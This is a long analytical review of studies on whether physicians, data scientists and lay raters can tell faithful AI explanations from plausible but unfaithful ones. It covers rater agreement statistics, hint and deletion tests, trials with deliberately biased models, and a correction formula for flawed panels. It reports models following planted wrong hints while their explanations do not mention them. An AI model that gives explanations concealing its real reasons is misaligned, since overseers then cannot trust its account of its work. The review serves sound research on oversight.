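A study of this kind would need about 21 physicians or 40 lay raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' ICC, 0.37 to 0.59, corresponds to a range of about 14 to 34 physicians. The researchers report one ICC for each group instead of one for each scale, so readers cannot tell whether the physicians agreed more about accuracy than about logical consistency.

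*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gap between one rater and a panel among experts who scored simulated counselling sessions conducted by AI. On four of the five scales, the ICC was 0.20 to 0.26 for one expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for the experts' average score. According to the paper, the higher figures should not be read as the reliability of the actual averages, because only eight to ten experts rated each session. For panels of that size, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78.

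*Faithful or Just Plausible* also compares the two groups of raters and concludes that they were "generally aligned", but its appendix tables give little support for this. The tables contain 45 correlations, one for each pairing of a lay scale with a physician scale within each model. Only eight are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Two of the eight are negative, meaning that lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand the more accurate and complete the physicians thought they were.

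Low reliability explains part of this. Two panels with reliabilities near 0.5 would correlate at only about 0.5 even if they were measuring the same thing. By that standard, the correlation between lay trust and physicians' scores for logical consistency is strong for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), but not for Claude (0.11). Lay trust correlated substantially with medical accuracy only for Gemini (0.47, compared with 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Claude). Both groups may have been responding to an answer's coherence, which a person can notice without knowing how the model arrived at the answer.

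### Causal tests on different questions

For the three counterfactual tests, the researchers switched to 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the step-removal test, the model answered a question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase quoted from the question. The researchers then masked one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again, so they removed evidence from the question rather than a step from the model's reasoning. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, and only 10% to 12% of steps met this criterion.

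The researchers infer from this test that the explanations were often unfaithful, partly because removing a step seemed to help more often than it hurt. But they compared two rates with different denominators. ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly at first, and masking a phrase made the answer wrong in 5% of attempts. It answered the other 8 incorrectly, and masking made the answer right in 31% of attempts. Masking therefore spoiled more answers than it rescued, about 4.6 against 2.5 per 100 questions. The same is true for the other two models. For Claude, the calculation gives a net loss of about 7.5 percentage points, which fits the 8-point fall in the appendix table but contradicts the 1-point fall in the main text.

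Repeated information in the case descriptions could also explain the low share of causal steps. In the researchers' own example, a baby has an immune disorder, and the model cites "recurrent bacterial infections". Masking those words leaves a later sentence saying that the baby has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so the model could have relied on the infections exactly as described in its explanation and still given the same answer. Such redundancy is a known weakness of erasure tests, and Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, raise it as a limitation of this study.

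The hint test gives stronger evidence. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini did not acknowledge the hint in any of their 100 explanations, and Claude acknowledged it in 51. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether it acknowledged it or not. The researchers counted acknowledgements with a keyword search, so they may have missed subtle ones. In the remaining test, they placed the correct answer at B in every worked example, but the models did not learn to favour B.

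The physicians rated advice on Reddit posts and never saw the reasoning about exam questions that the tests measured, so the study cannot show whether a high physician score goes with a faithful explanation. ChatGPT did best on all five physician scales but never acknowledged a hint, while Claude came second or close to it and acknowledged half of the hints. With three models and two unrelated tasks, that mismatch could easily be a coincidence, but the physicians' scores still provide no evidence about which model is most transparent.

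### What clinicians agree about

Other clinical studies report agreement ranging from almost perfect to almost none, depending largely on what the raters had to judge. Raters did not judge faithfulness in any of these studies.

Agreement is highest when raters look for a visible event. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the chatbot had given in to the patient, with a kappa of 0.94. At the low end, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.47 between two clinicians who judged whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. How much uncertainty is appropriate depends on the clinician's own view of the case.

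Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, gave models the evidence from 118 real deaths in China, without the official analysis and conclusion, and asked for a report on the cause of death. Two senior forensic pathologists then scored the reports against the official opinions, rating both the accuracy of the conclusion and the quality of the inference. For the four main models, the pathologists' agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.67 to 0.82 on conclusions but only 0.50 to 0.58 on inference. For a smaller model that the researchers ran on their own computers, agreement was similar on both, at 0.71 for conclusions and 0.72 for inference, but that model handled only 30 cases and the margins of error are wide.

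The pathologists had practised together on five cases and agreed on the scoring criteria, so their disagreement about inference was not due to a lack of instructions. Fu and colleagues think experts weigh parts of an analysis differently, with one caring more about logical rigour and another about ruling out alternatives. Gemini lost a point on one case because its report did not discuss poisoning, even though the toxicology results were negative. It is reasonable to expect that discussion in a forensic report, but its presence or absence does not show whether the model considered poisoning, since a model could consider it without writing it down, or add a standard sentence about it after settling on a cause.

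At one point, the researchers themselves infer how GPT-4o reasons from what it writes. They write that it occasionally uses "shortcut reasoning" and skips ruling out other causes. Their evidence is that its reports sometimes reach the right conclusion in few steps, which shows only that the written argument was short.

Raters can agree well about written reasoning when they have a good rubric. Jiang and colleagues report in their review that Revised-IDEA, a tool for scoring the reasoning in doctors' admission notes, reached an ICC of 0.84. But they point out that using such tools means assuming that what people write is a meaningful account of how they reasoned, which is much less justified for a language model.

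A rubric also helps explain why two studies of mental health chatbots reached opposite results. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a safety benchmark called VERA-MH. Six trained clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be suicidal, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. After every 30 conversations, the researchers calculated agreement so far and gave the clinicians general feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 at the first check, 0.78 at the second, and 0.77 over all 90 conversations. The researchers do not know whether it would have fallen further without these check-ins.

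In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses on eight broad qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to practise together, but their agreement (single-rater ICC) was only between 0.09 and 0.30 on every quality. They agreed least on how well a response made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this quality, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

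Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a response was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help. The VERA-MH rubric already covered this point, classing a failure to mention AI status as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". The VERA-MH clinicians also all worked for the same company, which may have helped them agree. Their agreement was therefore higher partly because they applied the same rule, whereas the psychiatrists' rubric left the rule open, which can lead to disagreement.

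Even with the VERA-MH form, some disagreements were extreme. Of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, 63 were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the most common combination. Bentley and colleagues also had an intended answer, which most agreement studies lack, because they had told each simulated user how great a suicide risk to portray. The clinicians' estimates of that risk matched the instructions 72% of the time, and nearly all the mismatched estimates were too low. This is an imperfect test of the clinicians, since the simulated users may not have portrayed the intended risk accurately.

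The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, although a severe harm can be unlikely. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters formed an overall impression of risk and expressed it on both scales. If raters do the same when judging reasoning, adding a "faithfulness" scale to a survey might only record their general opinion of the answer again.

Raters have some sense of when others will agree with them. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, had five clinicians read 125 invented journal entries written by an AI model, estimate suicide risk and state their confidence from 1 to 10. They were judging the fictional patient, not the model. Agreement among the clinicians (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 overall. It was 0.12 for the 42 entries with the lowest average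 confidence, 0.63 for the 62 in the middle and 1.0 for the 21 with the highest.

A study of faithfulness could collect confidence ratings in the same way, and these would probably show which explanations raters agree on. But confident ratings could still be wrong. Holley and colleagues could not test whether the confident ratings in their study were correct, because they treated the clinicians' consensus as the truth.

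### Testing physicians against measured faithfulness

No study described here asked physicians to rate medical explanations whose faithfulness researchers had already measured. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure faithfulness by comparing what influences a model's answer with the reasons the model gives, and applied it to 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient.

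The method has four steps. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment. It then rewrites the question with one concept removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Finally, they calculate two numbers for each concept C:

- The causal effect is D(answers without C ‖ answers with C), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is 0 if removing C leaves the answers unchanged.
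- The implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that cite C as a reason.

Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the concepts that matter and close to 0 if what it cites is unrelated to what matters. Because each question contains only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

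The average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models are old, and the uncertainty is large because there were only 30 questions (the 90% interval for Claude is 0.01 to 0.59). The individual cases are more useful than these averages for planning a test of physicians. In one, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. She is alert on arrival, insists she is fat and refuses fluids and meals. The question is which long-term treatment is best.

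For Claude, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest causal effect of any concept (0.32), but none of its explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs (0.07), and 96% cited her refusal of treatment (0.10). Low blood pressure and refusal of food are sensible to mention in such a case, so a physician could easily approve of the explanation. The question's faithfulness score was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so an experimenter would need clearer cases or many more samples before marking physicians right or wrong.

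The choice of cases also matters because physicians may treat a correct answer as a sign that the explanation is faithful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) found that correct answers depended less often than incorrect ones on the concepts the models cited. They had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and name five clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23% of the deletions changed the answer, with 21% doing so when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was incorrect. The share was lower for correct answers in all six models, although for one the gap could be chance. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

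If that is right, the physicians' accuracy scores in *Faithful or Just Plausible* would be a poor stand-in for faithfulness and might even be inversely related to it. But there are at least two other explanations. Easy questions, which models usually get right, may contain more redundant clues. And a model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any alteration, or even when asked the same question again. The results fit this second explanation too, because the less consistently a model answered the unaltered question, the more often deletions changed its answer (a correlation of −0.47 between consistency and the faithfulness score). A worked example raises the same doubt, since it counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose removal changed the answer, though the printed case summary does not mention the syndrome. It is unclear what the researchers removed. The method of Matton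 and colleagues protects better against such random changes because it uses 50 answers per version.

A good test of physicians would therefore use equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, with both faithful and unfaithful explanations for each kind. The researchers would match the explanations for length and fluency and ask physicians whether each concept influenced the model's answer. They could then calculate how often physicians recognise a concept that mattered and how often they wrongly credit one that did not, and check whether physicians credit more concepts when the answer is correct. If the physicians were as inconsistent as the five who rated the Reddit answers, averaging the ratings of 21 physicians would raise the highest possible correlation with measured faithfulness from 0.40 for one physician to about 0.89.

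Half of the physicians could also see how the model answered when each concept was removed from the question, the kind of intervention that Jiang and colleagues consider necessary for measuring faithfulness. If only these physicians did well, the problem would lie in the information raters usually get, not in their medical judgment. The closest experiments so far have instead shown clinicians deliberately biased models, so that the real reason for an error is known in advance.

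## Raters tested on models with a known flaw

Researchers who cannot tell which explanations are faithful can give a model a known flaw. They train the model to rely on something it should ignore, or hide part of the input from it, and then show people its answers and explanations without mentioning the flaw. Because the researchers know why the model goes wrong, they can count how many people identify the cause.

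Before testing raters, researchers have to confirm that the model learned the intended flaw. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate bone age from children's hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to the X-rays from one age group. They then added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and recorded how often it switched to the tagged group. They called a model flawed only if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound only if it switched less than 10% of the time for every spurious signal they tried, such as the tag.

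Most experiments that tested people on models with a known flaw date from 2020 to 2024. They used image classifiers and models of tabular data, and the explanations were mostly heatmaps, charts and single sentences, so the technology is outdated. The findings about people may still hold, since an experiment from July 2026 is consistent with them.

### A trial with hospital clinicians

The largest of these experiments is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. It tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, as US regulators had suggested in guidance. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states.

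The clinicians read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The other six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

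One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
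|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss. But they also added 1.5 points with the standard model, which had no planted bias. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to spot bias, the benefit should have been far larger with the biased models.

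The trial measured the share of clinicians' assessments that were correct, not whether clinicians thought a heatmap showed the model's real reasons. A clinician may have ignored the heatmap or looked at it without understanding it. Another may have noticed the highlighted bones, discounted the prediction and still got the diagnosis wrong, as clinicians did 27% of the time without any AI. Without heatmaps, most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. This is consistent with their following the model's predictions, but it does not show how they judged the explanations.

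Even when a model is sound, adding a heatmap to its prediction may also do little to improve people's accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

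### A flawed model and an unfaithful explanation

The biased models relied on signs of age, and their heatmaps showed this, so the heatmaps were faithful in the respect that mattered. A clinician should have rated the heatmaps high for faithfulness, even while giving the model a low rating. A clinician who called a heatmap unfaithful because no sensible model would diagnose pneumonia from bones would have been right to distrust the prediction but wrong about the explanation.

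Another kind of test gives raters an unfaithful explanation, which they should doubt however good the model is. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with clinicians. The researchers shuffled which factor went with which contribution in explanations of a model's insulin doses, without telling the clinicians. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled explanations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. This check makes the explanations fair test items with a known correct answer, but it also makes them easier to catch than unfaithful explanations that happen to make medical sense.

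The two tests require different skills. A rater who sees a faithful explanation only has to recognise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia to find the model's flaw, but recognising an unfaithful explanation takes something to compare it with, such as the model's behaviour on other cases. Asking raters only "Do you trust this?" cannot separate these skills.

### People who know how models work

Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the clinicians in the trial did not know AI models could be systematically biased. People who build models know this, and several experiments have tested whether that knowledge helps.

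For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells models for identifying dog breeds. The participants saw photographs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

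One model worked normally. Another had learned to rely on backgrounds, because every Great Pyrenees in its training set stood in snow and every Chihuahua against a blue sky. The test photographs had matching backgrounds, so this model could name the breed correctly by using the background instead of the dog. The remaining conditions were cruder: a model trained on random labels, a model with part of its network reset, and a normal model given breeds it had never seen.

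Participants firmly rejected the crudely flawed models, but mostly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. They had more trouble with the background model. With two of the three heatmap methods, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the normal model, so these heatmaps may have helped. With the third method, integrated gradients, participants slightly preferred the background model, giving it a mean rating of 3.05, compared with 2.81 for the normal model. For each method, most participants said that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many therefore noticed something odd but did not treat it as a reason to reject the model.

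Everyone in that experiment saw heatmaps, so it could not show what participants would have done without them. The 2022 study had a control group that saw only predictions. Of its 200 participants, about half had trained a model themselves, and some were told explicitly about possible spurious signals. The study tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores measure how sensitive a model is to a feature the user defined in advance, such as floppy ears or a pasted tag. The other kind shows the training images that most influenced a prediction.

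| Median rating, 1 to 5 | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Training examples** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected a flawed model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. However, among people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 3 to 2 and that of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. The warning may have made people more suspicious of every model without making them better at telling the models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

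Some failures were due to the explanations rather than the raters. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For the bone-age models, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 when the signal was a visible tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blurred background, so raters had little chance of finding the blur from those heatmaps. When the X-rays carried a tag that a sound model ignored, the heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap for a model that relied on the tag, so a rater who trusted them would have wrongly judged the sound model to be flawed.

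Data scientists did not do much better with charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven of them a model that predicted from US census data whether a person had a high income, along with charts showing how much each factor, such as age or education, contributed to the predictions. They prepared six issues for the participants to find and asked a question about each, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any call for more testing. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six.

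Participants noticed some issues far more often than others. Ten of the eleven recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to guide improvements. Neither issue required finding an error in the charts. The researchers created the other four issues by changing the data, and participants found these in only 11 of 44 opportunities. In one case, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age. Four people questioned the spike. Another saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

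In a second study, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and showed about half of them unfaithful explanations. These were charts with the factors' names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. People who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanation was, so they noticed a problem but attributed it to the model instead of the charts. They were also no more likely to voice suspicion of the charts, and no less likely to think the model was ready for use.

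*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. They were 17% less accurate about the data and the model when they had interpretability tools, and spent about a fifth as long on the task. The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

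### Lay people

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) used explanations written as short sentences, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. The researchers used AI systems that answer questions about pictures, and sometimes secretly gave them the pictures in greyscale. The 160 raters always saw the colour version. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw explanations. They rated the system's ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials and to understand the scene, as well as its overall competence.

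In one example, a system given a greyscale photograph said the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although the photograph contained no green. Sieker and colleagues think the systems guessed colours from the question or the context, so a rater could easily mistake a good guess for a colour the system had detected.

The researchers chose pictures that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. Ratings in the greyscale condition were therefore low throughout, but explanations raised them. Without explanations, the mean rating for recognising colours was between 1.69 and 1.84, depending on the system and the pictures. With explanations, it was between 1.93 and 2.36. This increase is a mistake because greyscale removes colour. The other ratings rose too, but an increase for shapes is not necessarily a mistake, because greyscale leaves shapes visible.

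Explanations did help a little on computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, where raters scored the systems' colour ability further below the other three abilities when they saw explanations. The gap grew from 0.31 points without explanations to 0.80 with them for one system, and from 0.35 to 0.50 for the other. On photographs, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.08 and from 0.17 to 0.11. The results may differ because the colour of grass or a tree can be inferred from context, but the colour of a computer-generated cube cannot.

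Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% a model would reach by predicting that everyone will pass. The explanations in the experiment contained no false statements.

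The experiment had 83 participants, each of whom judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's grades and other scores, and short profiles of similar candidates. These short profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model would have failed every Black man.

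The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, the most-informed group followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. They also trusted it more than the least-informed group did. In the least-informed group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully.

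Correll and colleagues call this added material "trust junk", a term from earlier work for displays that raise trust without giving insight into the model. Their experiment included no fair model, so it cannot show whether the extra material made people worse at telling fair models from unfair ones or just more favourable to any model. The groups differed significantly on racial fairness but not on gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

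### What each kind of expertise contributes

Raters with subject knowledge can judge whether a stated reason is good. Clinicians know that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but that knowledge helps only if they realise the model might be using bone density. Subject knowledge was most useful for checking answers, as when the testers in Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study rejected models that named the wrong breeds. It is less useful when the answer is right or the rater cannot check it. Physicians also judge chatbots' text inconsistently, as their low agreement on medical answers showed.

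People who know about models know that models can take shortcuts and what a heatmap is meant to show. This knowledge seems to have helped in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, where more experienced data scientists were less inclined to recommend a model whose charts were nonsense. But familiarity can also make people more trusting. One data scientist reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Background made no detectable difference when readers judged written reasoning instead of charts.

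Comparisons between these groups are weak evidence, because the clinicians diagnosed patients, the testers rated dog classifiers and the data scientists answered questions about incomes. None of these experiments varied both kinds of knowledge on the same task. A new experiment could do so by giving a random half of a group of clinicians a short lesson on how models learn shortcuts, then asking every clinician to diagnose the patient and say what the model had relied on.

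A rater can have either kind of expertise without knowing what a particular model does. In the bar exam experiment, the relevant evidence was a pattern in the model's decisions. Anyone could have seen it by looking at enough decisions, but the participants saw only eight.

### Using known-truth items to calibrate raters

Diagnostic medicine has long dealt with imperfect judges by measuring how often they are wrong. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports how well physicians recognise acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. They identified 73% of the X-rays that showed signs of it (their sensitivity) and cleared 84% of those that did not (their specificity).

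The standard for those X-rays was the combined opinion of at least six physicians, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Planting a flaw in a model avoids this problem, because whether an explanation is faithful then depends on what the researchers did to the model, not on anyone's opinion.

Raters' sensitivity (Se) is the share of unfaithful explanations they flag, and their specificity (Sp) is the share of faithful ones they do not flag.

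Suppose a panel has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. These figures are invented, but a panel with them would be useful. How much to trust its flags depends on how common unfaithful explanations are.

| Of 1,000 explanations | If 30% are unfaithful | If 5% are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful and flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Faithful but flagged | 140 | 190 |
| Total flagged | 320 | 220 |
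| Share of flags that are right | 56% | 14% |

The panel is equally good in both columns. When only 5% of explanations are unfaithful, there are so many faithful ones that the 20% the panel wrongly flags far outnumber the unfaithful ones it catches. The total number of flags is also misleading, because it falls only from 320 to 220 while the number of unfaithful explanations falls from 300 to 50. Someone who used the share of explanations flagged to estimate how often a model explains itself unfaithfully would report 22% when the true rate was 5%.

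If researchers know the panel's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for this. Let p be the true share of unfaithful explanations and A the share that the panel flags. The flags are a mixture of correct and false ones:

A = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (A + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.30 and (0.22 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.05, which are the true rates. The correction recovers the overall rate but does not identify which flags are right. It also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the panel then flags faithful and unfaithful explanations equally often.

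The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because dividing by 0.4 multiplies any error in the flagged share by 2.5. With 1,000 explanations and 220 flags, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about −1% to 11%, even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. When unfaithful explanations are rare, a small error in specificity distorts the estimate even more. If the panel's specificity were really 0.78 instead of 0.80, the same 220 flags would give an estimate of zero unfaithful explanations. Measuring a specificity near 0.80 to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 explanations known to be faithful.

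Faithful explanations are harder to obtain than unfaithful ones. An experimenter can produce an unfaithful explanation by planting a flaw in the model and checking that the explanation omits it. No test can fully prove that an explanation is faithful, so researchers have to use explanations that have passed a set of counterfactual tests. If some of these are actually unfaithful and the panel correctly flags them, the panel's specificity will look lower than it is.

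### Planted flaws and natural ones

The correction also assumes that raters catch natural flaws as often as planted ones, but planted flaws are probably easier to catch. Experimenters tend to choose extreme flaws, such as a model that uses only race and gender, so that the model's real reason is not in doubt. A pasted tag is also visible in one place, whereas real shortcuts can be diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on the type of X-ray scanner, which probably leaves no single spot for a heatmap to mark. Participants who know that a study is about judging AI may also look harder than they would at work.

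Other features of these experiments make the flaw harder to find. In the clinical trial, each clinician saw only three cases from a biased model, mixed with three from a standard one, and so had little chance to learn the pattern. Someone who used the same model every day might have noticed that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in old people. Planted flaws can also be arbitrary, and few people would think to check whether a model uses the blur behind a dog. Natural flaws often follow known patterns, such as a model's tendency to agree with a hint from the user, and raters can learn to look for these.

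An error in either direction carries through to the corrected rate. Suppose a panel catches 60% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones, and wrongly flags 20% of faithful explanations. If 30% of a model's explanations are unfaithful, the panel will flag 26% of all explanations, and a correction based on the planted flaws will give a rate of 15%, half the true figure. Researchers can reduce this risk by drawing some of their known-truth items from natural failures, such as explanations that omit a hint that a counterfactual test has shown to matter. They can also mix these items with ordinary ones so that raters do not know when they are being tested.

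## Readers asked which reasoning steps shaped later ones

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (August 2025), by Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg, tested whether people can follow the causes inside an ordinary chain of thought, rather than find a flaw that experimenters planted in the model. The researchers asked readers which earlier sentence had shaped a later one, and checked the answers by deleting sentences and seeing what the model wrote instead. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued in 2020 that people's opinions should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, and this study tested how accurate such opinions are.

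### An answer key made by deleting sentences

The researchers took 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved them with a written chain of thought, and another model split each chain into sentences. The researchers then chose a target sentence from the first 20, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the original model write the target again. A language model scored how similar in meaning the new sentence was to the original, from 1 to 10. If the meaning changed enough, the deleted sentence counted as crucial to the target.

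The researchers always ran the models on the same hardware and had them pick the most probable next word instead of sampling, so that only the deletion could change the result.

Each question showed the problem, the chain up to the target, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was crucial. The instructions defined the crucial sentence as the one whose absence would make the AI write a significantly different target. Readers also saw how the target would begin without that sentence, a hint that ordinary chatbot users never get.

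One printed example is a problem about James, who runs sprints. Readers chose from four earlier sentences, and the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model wrote something with a different meaning in place of the target sentence. Deleting any of the other three did not have this effect. The correct sentence contains no numbers and doesn't mention James, so a reader looking for the facts behind the target would pass over it.

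In another example, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 works out that a pair costs $8 and reaches the right total, $64. The target is the next sentence, "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the readers thought it depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price of $3. According to the answer key, it depended on the chain's opening words, "Okay, let's see". Without them, the model began to state the total cost instead of questioning it.

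### What the readers scored

Eighty graduates answered 50 questions each and got 29.0% right on average, where guessing would give 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Nobody did well, and the paper calls the failure universal, but some readers were probably better than others. Their scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points, and we would expect at most 6.4 if every reader had the same chance of getting a given question right.

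Readers' backgrounds made no measurable difference to their scores. Those with STEM degrees scored 28% and the others 30%. The score was 29% among readers who already knew what a model's reasoning text was and 30% among those who didn't, though only 12 people didn't. How often people used AI, how well they expected to do and how long they spent on a question also made no detectable difference. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a gap of a few points, but not one large enough to make any group good at the task.

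Readers did much better on text from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on text from Qwen3 (20.9%). The Qwen3 figure is below chance, so something was leading readers to the wrong sentences on those questions. The averages imply that 24 questions came from DeepSeek-R1 and 26 from Qwen3. With so few, the gap may be due as much to the particular questions as to the models.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers chose the same option. Eighty people guessing independently would essentially never agree that much even once, so the readers shared an idea of which sentence ought to matter. The most popular option was correct on 40% of these questions, or ten of them. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

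Ten out of 25 is weak evidence in either direction. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. The majority may have been somewhat more accurate than a typical reader, or no better than chance. The paper says accuracy falls as agreement rises, but its text gives the same 40% accuracy for agreement thresholds of 30% and 50% of readers.

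### What deletion misses

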